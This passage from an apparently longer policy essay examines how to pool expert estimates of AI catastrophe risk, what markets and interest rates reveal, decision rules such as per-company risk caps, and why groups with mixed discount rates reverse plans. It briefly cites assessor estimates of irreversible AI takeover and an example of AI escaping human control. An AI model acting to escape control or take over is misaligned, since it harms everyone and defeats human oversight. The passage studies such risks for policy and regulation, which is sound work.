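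The formulas also differ in their mathematical properties. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), when there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only method that keeps any forecast all the experts share and calculates the pooled probability of each outcome only from their probabilities for that outcome. Geometric pooling also keeps shared forecasts and, unlike linear pooling, is compatible with Bayes' rule. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) discusses another consistency requirement, that the answer shouldn't change if the agency divides an event into parts, pools each part and adds up the results. Linear pooling meets this requirement, but geometric pooling doesn't.

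Suppose, for example, that the concerned expert's 20% consists of 19% for AI escaping human control and 1% for people misusing it, while the sceptic's 0.12% consists of 0.01% and 0.11% respectively. The linear pool is still 10.1%, but listing the causes separately halves the geometric pool. If an agency pools the probabilities of the two causes and of "no catastrophe" geometrically, then adds up the two causes, its official risk estimate falls from 1.7% to about 0.85%.

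The geometric mean is also easier for one person to manipulate downwards. If the sceptic changes 0.12% to one in a million, the arithmetic average falls only from 10.1% to 10.0%, but the geometric mean falls from 1.7% to 0.05%. An estimate of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever anyone else thinks. An exaggerated high estimate distorts the arithmetic average more. If a third person joins the original two and claims 90%, the average rises to about 37%.

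Another supposed flaw of linear pooling, mentioned in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), is that it can make independent events look connected. Suppose one engineer thinks each of two safeguards has a 50% chance of failing, another thinks each has a 10% chance, and both consider the failures independent. The linear pool gives each failure a 30% chance and both together 13%, more than the 9% that independence would imply. For a regulator who doesn't know which engineer to believe, 13% is arguably the right answer, because the failure of one safeguard is evidence that the more pessimistic engineer is right.

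Some forecasters average several forecasts and then *extremize* the result, pushing it further from the *prior*, the forecast they shared before seeing any evidence. This improves accuracy on questions where people hold separate evidence. For example, if two people each see a different toss of a possibly biased coin come up heads, each might reasonably put the chance of heads next time at two-thirds. The average is also two-thirds, but someone who knew of both tosses would say three-quarters.

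Extremizing does not work well when people disagree about the prior, the probability they start from before considering the evidence. One version that has worked well on real data adds the two people's evidence together on the log-odds scale. For estimates of 20% and 0.12%, it gives about 0.03% if the prior is 50%, but about 23% if the prior is 0.1%. Extremizing is therefore a poor fit for the dispute between the sceptics and the concerned experts.

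Elkin and Pettigrew conclude in *Opinion Pooling* that no single pooling method works for every occasion. For a decision about a catastrophe, the arithmetic average is more defensible when people disagree about which picture of the world is right, as they largely seem to about AI risk. The geometric mean suits panels whose members have each examined different evidence. An agency should choose its formula before it sees the estimates, because anyone who knows them can work out which formula favours which policy.

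### Bets on the end of the world

A prediction market would not give a useful probability of extinction, though for other events it might reduce the need to rely on experts and committees. People trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. The price of an extinction contract would be close to zero even if all the traders expected extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the money.

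In a bet on the end of the world, as in a bargain over policy, the worried side has to be paid in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about AI. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Ignoring interest, the bet favours Yudkowsky if the risk is above 50% and Caplan if it is below. If either could earn 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, the threshold falls to about 35%.

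Such bets work less well for smaller risks. On a ten-year loan of $100, again ignoring interest, Ana should agree to repay up to about $111 if the world survives, and Chen should accept anything above $100.50, so they could make a deal. But if Chen thinks there is a 10% chance that Ana will go bankrupt or refuse to pay, Chen would want nearly $112, which is more than Ana should agree to. Ana also gains little from the loan unless she has something worth spending it on soon.

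Interest rates might reveal the beliefs of far more people, as Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). People have less reason to save if they expect to die soon or expect AI to make them much richer. Either belief, if widespread, should push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). Chow, Halperin and Mazlish inferred from the low long-term real rates at the time that markets did not expect AI to bring either extinction or explosive growth in the next few decades.

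That inference is stronger against an imminent upheaval than against a moderate risk. In the Ramsey rule, a yearly chance of extinction raises the interest rate by the same amount. Ana's estimate of 10% over ten years adds about one percentage point. The concerned group's estimate of 20% by 2100, spread evenly from 2023, adds only about 0.3 points, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing, central banks and ordinary changes in growth. Low rates in 2023 were therefore little evidence of whether the sceptics or the concerned group were right.

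Another objection is that an investor who thinks the market is too calm profits only if other investors come to agree before the catastrophe, which may take decades. Some people may also respond to AI by saving more, because they expect to lose their jobs and want to own shares in whatever replaces them. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term US bond yields tended to fall around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. In a simple economic model, this could mean that investors came to expect slower growth, or that they lowered their estimates of extreme outcomes. The fall in yields doesn't show whether investors thought extinction or abundance had become less likely.

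Even in a perfect market, prices would depend most on the beliefs of the people with the most money to invest, so prices are a strange basis for deciding how much danger everyone should face.

### When nobody chooses

If a government adopts no rule, each developer acts on its own estimate. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the result in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides independently whether it would do more good than harm, the action happens as soon as one of them judges it worthwhile. That person has probably overestimated its value the most, so the group acts too often even if everyone means well.

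Suppose five developers could each build a system whose true probability of catastrophe is 5%. Each would go ahead if it put the risk below 2.2%, the threshold in the running example at a 1% discount rate. Their estimates are independent, and each has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of three of the truth. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, each developer has about a 23% chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one of the five does is about 73%.

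Real developers read the same research, so their errors are probably related, which weakens the effect. Commercial pressure makes matters worse by giving them all a reason to underestimate the risk. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position hold back and act more as the group would, for instance by following the majority's judgment, but that is a lot to expect of a company whose rivals may not do the same.

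In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told the magazine that many signatories did not want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option to slow down later with a third party's support.

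Requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem. The developer with the highest estimate of the danger could stop a project that all the others had correctly judged safe. The more developers who hold a veto, the more likely it is that one of them has badly overestimated the danger.

### Two proposed decision rules

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence comes close to a system of vetoes. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Nobody has to calculate a probability to apply this rule. If scientists disagree as much as the sceptics and the concerned group do, there is no consensus and the ban stays.

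Applied to drinking water, this rule would keep the treatment plant running in both versions of Happyville, because the public is frightened in the original story and the assessors are worried in the reverse one. This caution is attractive if a wrong decision to go ahead is irreversible and a wrong decision to wait is not. But a large enough minority of scientists, or a cascade of public fear, could delay real benefits for decades. The statement also doesn't settle Baum's three choices of which scientists count, how to measure their agreement and how much agreement is enough.

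AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a cap on the estimated existential risk from each frontier company. The government would appoint several independent risk assessors and give them the same access to each company as its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a coming period. A weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company, would have to stay below the cap, for example 1% a month. This is linear pooling, and the choice of pooling method again affects the decision. If two equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 3% and 0.01%, the arithmetic average is about 1.5% and the company would have to reduce its risk. The geometric mean of their odds gives about 0.2%, and the company could carry on.

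The cap of 1% a month per company is an illustration, and a loose one. AI Futures Project imagines assessors who put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed, and at about 40% if regulation slows it as much as the US could manage while staying ahead of China. Three companies that each incurred 1% a month would reach 40% in about 17 months. The proposal contrasts this level of risk with the US aviation regulator's limit for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion per flight hour. The cap thus reflects what the US might achieve alone, and is not evidence of what Americans would accept.

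AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a hostile government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. Limits on how companies use their computing power are easier to check and harder to manipulate, but they give a company no credit for making its systems safer.

The assessors would also have to judge how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds an economic model of the cap with numbers based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Without further protection, the final AI model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the cap. If safety research is as productive as those judgments imply, a company that devoted all its computing power to it would need at least 17 months to bring the risk down to the cap. The scenario allows at most 30 months for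 development, which is 18 months at full speed plus a year's delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline. Two assessors who agree about the danger of today's systems could therefore disagree about whether the cap is achievable, and the government would have to write the rule before finding out who was right.

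## Why a group with mixed discount rates changes its mind

Ana and Ben, from the running example, agree on the probability of a catastrophe, but Ana discounts at 1% a year and Ben at 5%. A government that gives them equal weight might average their discount factors, which amounts to averaging the values they place on a policy. That government would not stick to its plans, even though Ana and Ben would each stick to their own.

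### A pause that never comes

Suppose that letting AI developers continue brings an immediate benefit of 10 units, while pausing for safety work brings 12.8 units ten years later. The government must decide whether to pause now and whether to plan a pause for year 20. The table shows what each benefit is worth today.

| Benefit | Ana (1%) | Ben (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units now | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
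| 12.8 units in year 10 | 11.58 | 7.76 | 9.67 |
| 10 units in year 20 | 8.19 | 3.68 | 5.93 |
| 12.8 units in year 30 | 9.48 | 2.86 | 6.17 |

The government lets developers carry on today and promises a pause in year 20. When year 20 arrives, it faces the choice in the first two rows, 10 units immediately or 12.8 units in ten years, so it drops the pause. It could then sincerely promise another pause for year 40 and drop that one too.

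Neither citizen has changed their mind. Ana wants a pause on both occasions, and Ben always opposes it. But Ana would gain 1.58 units from a pause now and Ben would lose 2.24, whereas Ana would gain 1.30 units in today's terms from a pause in year 20 and Ben would lose only 0.82. Ben objects only weakly to a distant pause because he gives little weight to anything that far away, and his objection grows stronger as the date approaches. The government would abandon its plan soon after year 11, because it favours only pauses more than about 8.7 years away.

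The averaged discount factors imply a discount rate that falls over longer time horizons, so the government is less patient about the near future than about the far future. Economists call this pattern *present bias*.

A government that discounted everything at 3%, halfway between the two rates, would avoid this reversal. It would always value the later benefit less than the earlier one (9.48 units against 10), so it would never promise a pause. A compromise rate fails for a different reason, which appears only when policies have effects at several dates.

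### The theorems of Zuber and of Jackson and Yariv

In *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), the economist Stéphane Zuber asked when a society whose members each have their own stream of consumption can respect unanimous preferences, keep to its plans and ignore the past. To do all three, society needs a welfare function that is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Preferences are stationary if postponing two options equally never changes their ranking. Society's preferences can be stationary only if everyone has the same constant discount rate.

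Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved a similar theorem for a group whose members all experience the same stream of outcomes. (A journal published the theorem in 2015.) Their version suits AI catastrophe better, because nobody can choose a private amount of human survival. If the group's preferences vary smoothly with the outcomes, these five premises cannot all hold:

1. Each person discounts at a constant rate, and people's rates differ.
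2. Everyone experiences the same stream of outcomes, though people may value those outcomes differently.
3. If everyone prefers one stream to another, society does too.
4. Society is time consistent, in a strong sense that includes stationarity.
5. Nobody is a dictator, whose discount rate and values society shares.

"Dictator" has a broader meaning here than in most of social choice theory, where it means someone who gets their way whatever anyone else prefers. Pakhnin (2021) points out in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* that a rule that always adopts the preferences of the person with the median discount rate would count as dictatorial, even though that person differs from one group to another.

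### A policy that only the compromise rejects

The proof starts from a 1960 result by Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a society meeting the fourth premise must discount at a single constant rate. Jackson and Yariv then show that this rate must belong to one of the members. If society were more patient than every member, it would sometimes prefer a larger, later benefit when all of them preferred a smaller, earlier one. The opposite would happen if it were less patient than every member.

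The harder case is a rate in between, such as the 3% that Iris, a third citizen, uses. A cap on AI might protect jobs now, delay new medicines in twenty years and prevent serious harm in forty. The next table gives invented effects for two versions of such a cap and their present value at each rate.

| Policy | Now | Year 20 | Year 40 | Ana (1%) | Iris (3%) | Ben (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
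| No cap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First cap | +5 | −19 | +17 | +0.84 | −0.31 | +0.31 |
| Second cap | +6 | −19 | +14 | −0.17 | −0.21 | +0.90 |

Suppose for now that society consists only of Ana and Ben. Both prefer the first cap to no cap, Ana mostly for the gain in year 40 and Ben for the gain now. A government that discounts at 3% rejects the cap, because it discounts the late gain much more than Ana does and the loss in year 20 much less than Ben does. Jackson and Yariv show that such a policy exists for any government rate that lies between members' rates but matches none of them. The only way left to respect unanimity is to adopt one member's rate. A similar construction with more dates shows that society must also adopt that member's values.

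Many policies are simpler and cause no such conflict. The rule in the running example has a cost now and only benefits afterwards. If a rule like that is worthwhile at both 1% and 5%, it is worthwhile at every rate in between, so a group using a compromise rate won't reject it when its members agree to adopt it. Jackson and Yariv report that consistent compromises are possible if any two options differ only by moving benefits in one direction through time. A regulator comparing simple delays might never face the problem, but one comparing whole programmes of AI policy could.

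Voting would not settle the matter either. If Ana, Iris and Ben vote on the three policies in the table, Ana and Ben choose the first cap over no cap, Iris and Ben choose the second cap over the first, and Ana and Iris choose no cap over the second. The votes form a cycle in which each policy loses to another. Iris has the median discount rate, but the most and least patient citizens can together outvote her. Jackson and Yariv prove that when people value outcomes alike but no majority shares one discount rate, majority voting always produces such a cycle over some set of policies.

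Voting works better if people choose only among each voter's ideal plan. Pakhnin describes a 1978 proposal of this kind, under which the ideal plan of the person with the median discount rate wins. The proposal avoids the cycle by excluding most possible policies from the vote.

### Counting agreement at every discount rate

Ana and Ben's support for the first cap looks a little like spurious unanimity, since they want it for different reasons. In *Social discount rate*, Hayashi and Lombardi (2020) weaken the Pareto principle for cases like this, counting an agreement only if each person would still prefer the policy at every member's discount rate. They reason that patience depends partly on upbringing and circumstances, so a group should not hold each person solely responsible for their rate.

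The weaker principle still rules out averaging Ana's and Ben's rates. The first cap is worthwhile at both 1% and 5%, so it passes the new test, and a government that rejects it at 3% still overrules an agreement that counts under the principle. Hayashi and Lombardi prove that society must use one member's discount rate, although it may combine everyone's values for outcomes. If the rule for combining preferences also treats people alike and responds smoothly to changes in their preferences, it must belong to a family of rules that includes choosing the median, lowest or highest rate. This is much less restrictive than full dictatorship, because the person whose rate is used does not also set the values.

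### Three meanings of consistency

The fourth premise combines requirements that Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, separate into three properties.

| Property | Requirement | Does the averaging government meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | The ranking of two dated outcomes stays the same if both move equally far into the future | No |
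| Time invariance | The government uses the same method of ranking future outcomes whatever the calendar date | Yes |
| Time consistency | The government still prefers its plan when the time comes to carry it out | No |

The averaging government violates stationarity from the first day. It prefers 10 units now to 12.8 in ten years, but reverses that ranking when both benefits are twenty years further away. It later abandons its original plan only because, in year 20, it starts again with equal weights and treats that year as the present.

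Yoram Halevy showed in 2015 that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A group with mixed discount rates cannot have stationary preferences unless it follows one person's rate or gives up something else, such as the Pareto principle. So it can be time invariant or time consistent, but not both. Millner and Heal argue that Jackson and Yariv's proof assumes time invariance, and that a group that gives it up can respect all its members and still keep to its plans.

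### Sixty people choosing for others

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested whether people who choose for a group behave like the averaging government. Sixty participants in Los Angeles each made 38 choices that affected groups of three. These choices set other participants' pay, not the chooser's own.

Tokens of three colours stood for benefits at three dates, so nobody had to wait for a reward. The rates at which each group member could exchange tokens for money gave that member a discount factor. A member with a factor of 0.9 per period would get 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. The researchers could therefore control how patient each member was, which they could not have done with members' real attitudes to waiting.

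In one choice, an early option paid the three members 105, 105 and 80, a total of 290, and a later option paid them 32, 144 and 80, a total of 256. In the matching choice, both benefits came one period later. The early option then paid 21, 95 and 80, a total of 196, and the later option paid 6, 130 and 80, a total of 216. Someone who maximised the total would therefore switch from the early option to the later one, and more than a third of participants did so on this pair.

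Of the sixty participants, 75% showed present bias across the matched pairs, and only one was time consistent. The others showed the opposite bias or reversed their choices without a clear pattern. A participant could count as inconsistent without reversing their choice in every pair. Just under a third of participants acted as if they cared only about the group's total payoff, while the rest also disliked unequal payoffs to some degree.

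The experiment shows that adding up other people's interests can produce reversals even when no one is tempted by an immediate reward. It is weaker evidence about how governments keep promises. Participants saw the payoffs already converted into present values, so they may not have noticed that one choice was a postponed version of another. In extra sessions that displayed the tokens and discount factors, people chose much the same way, but they still never had to make a plan and later decide whether to keep it.

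### Shifting weight to the patient

Millner and Heal's way of restoring consistency is to change people's weights as time passes:

new weight ∝ old weight × that person's discount factor for the time elapsed

If Ana and Ben start with equal weights, Ana's weight rises to 69% after twenty years and Ben's falls to 31%. Pausing in year 20 is then worth 10.4 units and carrying on is worth 10, so the government keeps its promise. After a century, Ana would have 98% of the weight. The formula resembles the bargains between people with different beliefs, except that influence moves to the more patient person instead of the better forecaster. Millner and Heal presented the formula as the only one that works, but a correction published under the same title (Ma 2023) gives an example in which other weights also restore consistency.

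Millner and Heal offer an interpretation that makes this look less unfair to Ben. The government can keep equal weights for ever if it counts everyone's welfare from the day the plan began, including welfare already enjoyed. Suppose Ana and Ben receive a constant, endless flow of benefits. By year 20, Ben has had about 63% of everything he valued at the start, and Ana only 18% of what she valued. Ana has more influence over what remains because a larger part of what she valued is still to come.

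The argument is most convincing when people's shares can differ. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2018) studies people who save together and divide what they consume. Sharing efficiently means that impatient people take relatively more early on and patient people relatively more later, so the weights shift over time. Ben could agree to this because he gets relatively more early on in return for his declining influence.

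Even then, the deal may be hard to carry through. Hayashi and Lombardi imagine a patient person and an impatient person who cares only about today. An efficient plan gives the impatient person some resources on the first day and nothing afterwards. Hayashi and Lombardi doubt that a planner could stick to this on the second day, when that person has nothing.

A catastrophe makes the arrangement harder to justify, because everyone suffers it together. The formula still makes the government consistent, but Ben and Ana can't divide humanity's survival so that he gets more of it early and she gets more later. He would lose influence and get nothing in return unless the government compensated him another way, such as with lower taxes now.

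The group's membership also changes during a long pause. People who become citizens after the plan begins never agreed to its weights, and they may be as impatient as Ben was at the start. Pakhnin reports that Millner and Heal consider time consistency more attractive for choices within a generation and time invariance more suitable for choices between generations. A government that lets each new generation decide again will therefore tend to face the reversal problem again.

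### Averaging dates instead of discount factors

In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) found a way to keep both stationarity and the Pareto principle for a narrower kind of choice, in which a single benefit arrives at an uncertain date. Society averages each person's *certainty equivalent*, the definite date that the person would find just as good as the uncertain one.

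Suppose a safe medical AI has a 50% chance of arriving now and a 50% chance of arriving in a hundred years. Ana would find this gamble as good as certain arrival in about 38 years, and Ben in about 14. If the group gives their equivalent dates equal weight, it treats the gamble like certain arrival in about 26 years. If both possible arrival dates are delayed by ten years, the equivalent dates for Ana, Ben and the group all move ten years later, so adding the same delay to two options never changes the group's ranking.

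The group also needs a discount rate for definite dates. Under the theorem of Mu and colleagues, the reciprocal of the group's rate is the weighted average of the reciprocals of people's rates. For Ana and Ben, this gives a group rate of about 1.7%. At that rate the group would always choose the pause in the earlier example, because 12.8 units in ten years are worth about 10.8 now.

The drawback is that the group no longer maximises expected discounted utility. At a discount rate of 1.7%, one unit of benefit is worth 1 if it arrives now and about 0.19 if it arrives in a hundred years, so an even chance of each has an expected value of about 0.59. The group instead values this gamble at 0.65, the same as one unit arriving in 26 years. A cost-benefit analyst who weighted each outcome by its probability would therefore value the gamble differently from the group.

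The method also cannot evaluate a whole AI policy, because it covers one benefit at one uncertain date, while a cap on capabilities has costs and benefits in many years. Mu and colleagues add that the impossibility need not arise for a single benefit whose date is certain, since any discount rate between the group's lowest and highest is consistent with the preferences everyone shares. That is why a rate of 3% could work for the promised pause but not for the first cap.

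### Binding a later government

A government can also expect that it will want to change its mind and make that harder to do. It might put the pause into a statute that only a large majority can repeal, sign a treaty, or require developers to deposit money that they lose if they don't stop. In the example, the government gains 0.33 units by dropping the pause in year 20, so the penalty it faces for repeal has to be larger than that. Jackson and Yariv conclude more generally that a group that takes more than one person's time preferences into account will either need commitment devices or reverse its decisions.

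Such a law still needs a way to respond to evidence. By year 20, tests might show that the danger has passed, which would be a good reason to cancel the pause. Reaching the planned date provides no new evidence. The law could therefore let regulators lift the pause if systems pass specified tests, while making it hard for legislators to lift it simply because the burden has become immediate.

If the government cannot commit to a plan, it can still plan around its own future behaviour. Pakhnin describes a "sophisticated" planner, who predicts these reversals and chooses the best plan that later decision-makers will actually follow. This planner would not count on the pause in year 20 and might look for safety measures that need less restraint at the last moment.

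### An AI agent with two objectives

The same problem can affect an AI system that serves several people or pursues several goals. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) proved an impossibility theorem for reinforcement learning, where a software agent learns to choose actions that earn numerical rewards. In the standard set-up, these rewards are *Markovian*, meaning they depend only on the current situation and action.

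Pitis assumes that each objective gives a consistent ranking of uncertain futures, and requires the same of the combined agent. The agent must also be indifferent between two options whenever they rank equally under every objective. If the objectives can have different discount factors, no Markovian reward for the combined agent meets these conditions in general.

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses at each step between work and play. Play earns 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5 per step, while work earns 0.3 and has a factor of 0.9. Adding up the discounted rewards gives these totals:

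| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But if the agent repeats this calculation at every step, it always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

To avoid this, the agent needs some memory. Pitis multiplies each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step, much as Millner and Heal do for people. After one step, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working. This means the same action in the same situation must earn a different reward depending on what came before. To track this, the agent only has to store one extra number for each objective, not its full history.

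An agent that follows this rule perfectly could keep serving its first users' preferences long after people's wishes have changed. Pitis suggests a compromise called "historical discounting", in which the agent mixes the old, shifted weights with fresh ones at every step. In one test, people gradually came to value occasional play during the first ten steps. With 90% of the mix on the old weights, the agent played once, worked for 14 steps and then played every tenth step. By the original preferences, this was worth 3.105 out of a possible 3.200, compared with 2.635 with only fresh weights. A statute on AI could similarly become easier to repeal over time, for example by requiring a smaller majority each decade.

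## Why discount rates might fall with distance

The government that averaged Ana's and Ben's discount factors was less patient about the near future than about the far future, so it broke its promises. Yet many economists think governments should discount the far future at a lower rate than the near future. Their arguments rest on uncertainty about interest rates, uncertainty about economic growth, or disagreement between people. The three arguments produce similar schedules of discount rates, but they do not apply equally well to an AI catastrophe.

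### Uncertain interest rates

In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman considered a government that must invest now without knowing what return capital will earn in the distant future. The return matters because money spent on one project could have earned it elsewhere. Weitzman argued that the government should average the possible discount factors rather than the possible rates.

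Suppose the rate will be either 1% or 5% for ever, with equal probability. A benefit of $1,000 in 100 years is worth about $368 today at 1% and $7 at 5%, so its expected present value is about $187. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give only $50. The *certainty-equivalent discount rate* is the single rate that gives the same answer as averaging the factors:

certainty-equivalent rate = −(1/t) × ln(average discount factor)

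| Years away | Factor at 1% | Factor at 5% | Average factor | Certainty-equivalent rate | Share of the average due to the 1% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.756 | 2.8% | 60% |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.344 | 2.1% | 88% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 1.7% | 98% |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.00005 | 0.068 | 1.35% | Almost 100% |

The two rates remain equally likely throughout, but the 1% rate comes to dominate the average because discounting at 5% removes nearly all the value of a distant benefit. By year 200, the average discount factor is practically half the 1% factor. Halving a factor over 200 years is equivalent to adding about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly rate. This addition shrinks as the horizon lengthens, so the certainty-equivalent rate tends to 1%. Weitzman proved that the certainty-equivalent rate tends to the lowest rate on any list of possible long-run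 rates, as long as none is negative.

The discount rate falls more with distance when the possible rates are further apart. *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a rate that is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The certainty-equivalent rate is then 3.96% for a benefit one year away and 1.69% for one 100 years away. If the possible rates were 3% and 5%, which have the same average, the certainty-equivalent rate at 100 years would still be about 3.6%.

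The fall also depends on lasting uncertainty. If a coin toss each year set that year's rate at 1% or 5%, high and low years would largely cancel out, and the certainty-equivalent rate would be 2.98% at every horizon. In *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), Richard Newell and William Pizer looked for lasting uncertainty in two centuries of US interest rates. In a model where interest rates wander with no tendency to return to a normal level, the rate for discounting from one year to the one before falls from 4% today to 2% in a hundred years. In a model where rates do tend to return to normal, it takes three hundred years to reach 2%.

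Weitzman also described a case in which only the later discount rate is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the rate will be 3% for thirty years and then either 1% or 5% forever. Benefits in the first thirty years are still discounted at 3%. A benefit of $1,000 in year 130 is worth $76 today, compared with $20 at a constant 3%. Discounting at 3% for the first thirty years still reduces later benefits to about 41% of their year-30 value, but after that the effective rate falls gradually toward 1%.

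### Averaging future values instead

Christian Gollier pointed out that the same reasoning seems to work in reverse. A government could calculate what its spending would have earned by the later date, instead of converting the future benefit into today's money. One dollar invested for 100 years grows to $2.72 at 1% and to $148 at 5%. The average is about $75.57, which a constant rate of 4.3% would also produce. With this method, the certainty-equivalent rate rises with the horizon toward the highest possible rate, 5%.

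The choice of method can decide whether a project passes. Suppose a project costs $1 now and pays $10 in 100 years. Its expected present value is $1.87, so it looks worthwhile. But investing the dollar in the market would yield $75.57 on average over the same period, so the project looks far worse than the market by that measure.

Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). Both methods had counted a dollar as equally valuable whatever the return on capital turned out to be. But people would be much richer after a century of 5% returns than after a century of 1% returns, so an extra dollar would do less for them. The correct average weights each case by both its probability and the value of an extra dollar in it.

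The numbers are simplest when η is 1, so that doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar. In Gollier and Weitzman's model, people then consume the same amount today whatever the return will be. A dollar today is therefore equally valuable in both cases, and the average of present values needs no correction. By year 100, however, people in the 5% case consume about 55 times as much as people in the 1% case, so an extra dollar is worth about 1/55 as much to them. Adjusting for this gives the 1% case about 98% of the weight in the average of future values. The weighted average of $2.72 and $148 is $5.34, which is what a dollar becomes after 100 years at 1.7%, the same rate that the average of present values gives.

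If η is not 1, people's consumption today depends on the return they expect, so the average of present values needs adjusting too. The certainty-equivalent rate still falls towards the lowest possible rate. This result assumes that the return, once known, is permanent. Gollier found separately that the discount rate should be the same for every time horizon if returns in different years are unrelated.

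### Uncertain growth

The Ramsey rule leads to a falling rate without starting from market returns. In its simple form, δ + η × g, growth (g) is assumed to be known. Gollier (2008), in *Discounting with fat-tailed economic growth*, works out the discount rate when growth is uncertain.

Uncertainty about future income makes saving more valuable. Suppose η is 1 and people in the future will have an income of either 50 or 150, with equal probability, instead of a certain 100. An extra dollar is worth twice as much at an income of 50 as at 100, and two-thirds as much at 150. The average is 1.33, so the uncertainty makes the extra dollar a third more valuable. Economists call saving for this reason *precautionary*.

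To find the effect on the discount rate, let X be the growth in the logarithm of consumption over t years. Growth multiplies the value of an extra dollar by e^(−ηX). If X follows a bell curve with mean μt and variance V, the average of e^(−ηX) is e^(−ημt + ½η²V). Multiplying by e^(−δt) for pure time preference and converting the result to a yearly rate gives the extended Ramsey rule:

discount rate = δ + ημ − ½η² × V/t

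The last term is the precautionary effect. It grows with the horizon only if V/t does. If each year's shock to growth is independent of the others, with variance σ², the variances add up to V = σ²t, so V/t is σ² at every horizon and the discount rate is constant. Gollier uses US figures for 1889 to 1978, when consumption grew by 1.8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 3.6%. With δ at 0 and η at 2, the precautionary effect lowers the rate from 3.6% to about 3.34% for both next year and the year 2500.

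Persistent shocks to growth accumulate, so the variance of cumulative growth, V, rises faster than the time horizon, t. If 30% of each year's deviation from normal growth carries over to the next year, the precautionary effect roughly doubles at long horizons, to about half a percentage point. Most of that increase comes within a few years, and Gollier doesn't think it can justify different rates for different centuries.

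Permanent uncertainty about the trend has a much larger effect. Suppose the trend is equally likely to be 1% or 3% a year. With the other numbers unchanged, the discount rate would be 1.74% if people knew the trend was 1% and 5.74% if they knew it was 3%. Averaging the two discount factors gives a rate of about 3.7% today, 2.4% at 100 years and 2% at 300. The arithmetic is the same as Weitzman's, but here the rates differ because future people may be poorer or richer, not because of anything observed in financial markets.

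At very long horizons, the result depends on growth rates that are extremely unlikely. If a bell curve with the same mean (2%) and standard deviation (1%) replaces the two possible trends, the discount rate falls by 0.02 percentage points for every year of distance and becomes negative after about 187 years, because the curve includes a small chance that the economy will shrink forever. Nobody can measure that chance, and few governments would want their policies to depend so heavily on it.

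The risk of disasters that leave survivors poorer also lowers the discount rate. In *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?*, Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (2014) report an estimate by Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang that the risk of events such as a deadly pandemic or an economic collapse could reduce the rate by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points if η is 2. The risk of extinction raises the rate, because nobody would be left to need the savings. The effect of AI risk on the rate therefore depends on which kind of disaster people fear.

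### Disagreement between people

For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman asked economists what real interest rate a government should use to discount the costs and benefits of projects to address climate change. He received 2,160 answers, ranging from −3% to 27%. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich 2024) gives their mean as 3.96% and their standard deviation as 2.94%. Weitzman averaged the economists' discount factors in the same way he had earlier averaged discount factors for uncertain rates.

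The answers closely followed a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail of high values. For a gamma distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the average discount factor is (1 + t s²/m)^(−m²/s²). The speed at which this factor shrinks gives Weitzman's formula:

R(t) = m / (1 + t s²/m)

R(t) is a *forward rate*, the rate for discounting from one year to the year before. The certainty-equivalent rate, which discounts from a future year back to today, is the average of the forward rates between now and then, so it falls more slowly. With m at 4% and s at 3%, s²/m is 0.0225 and the rates are as follows.

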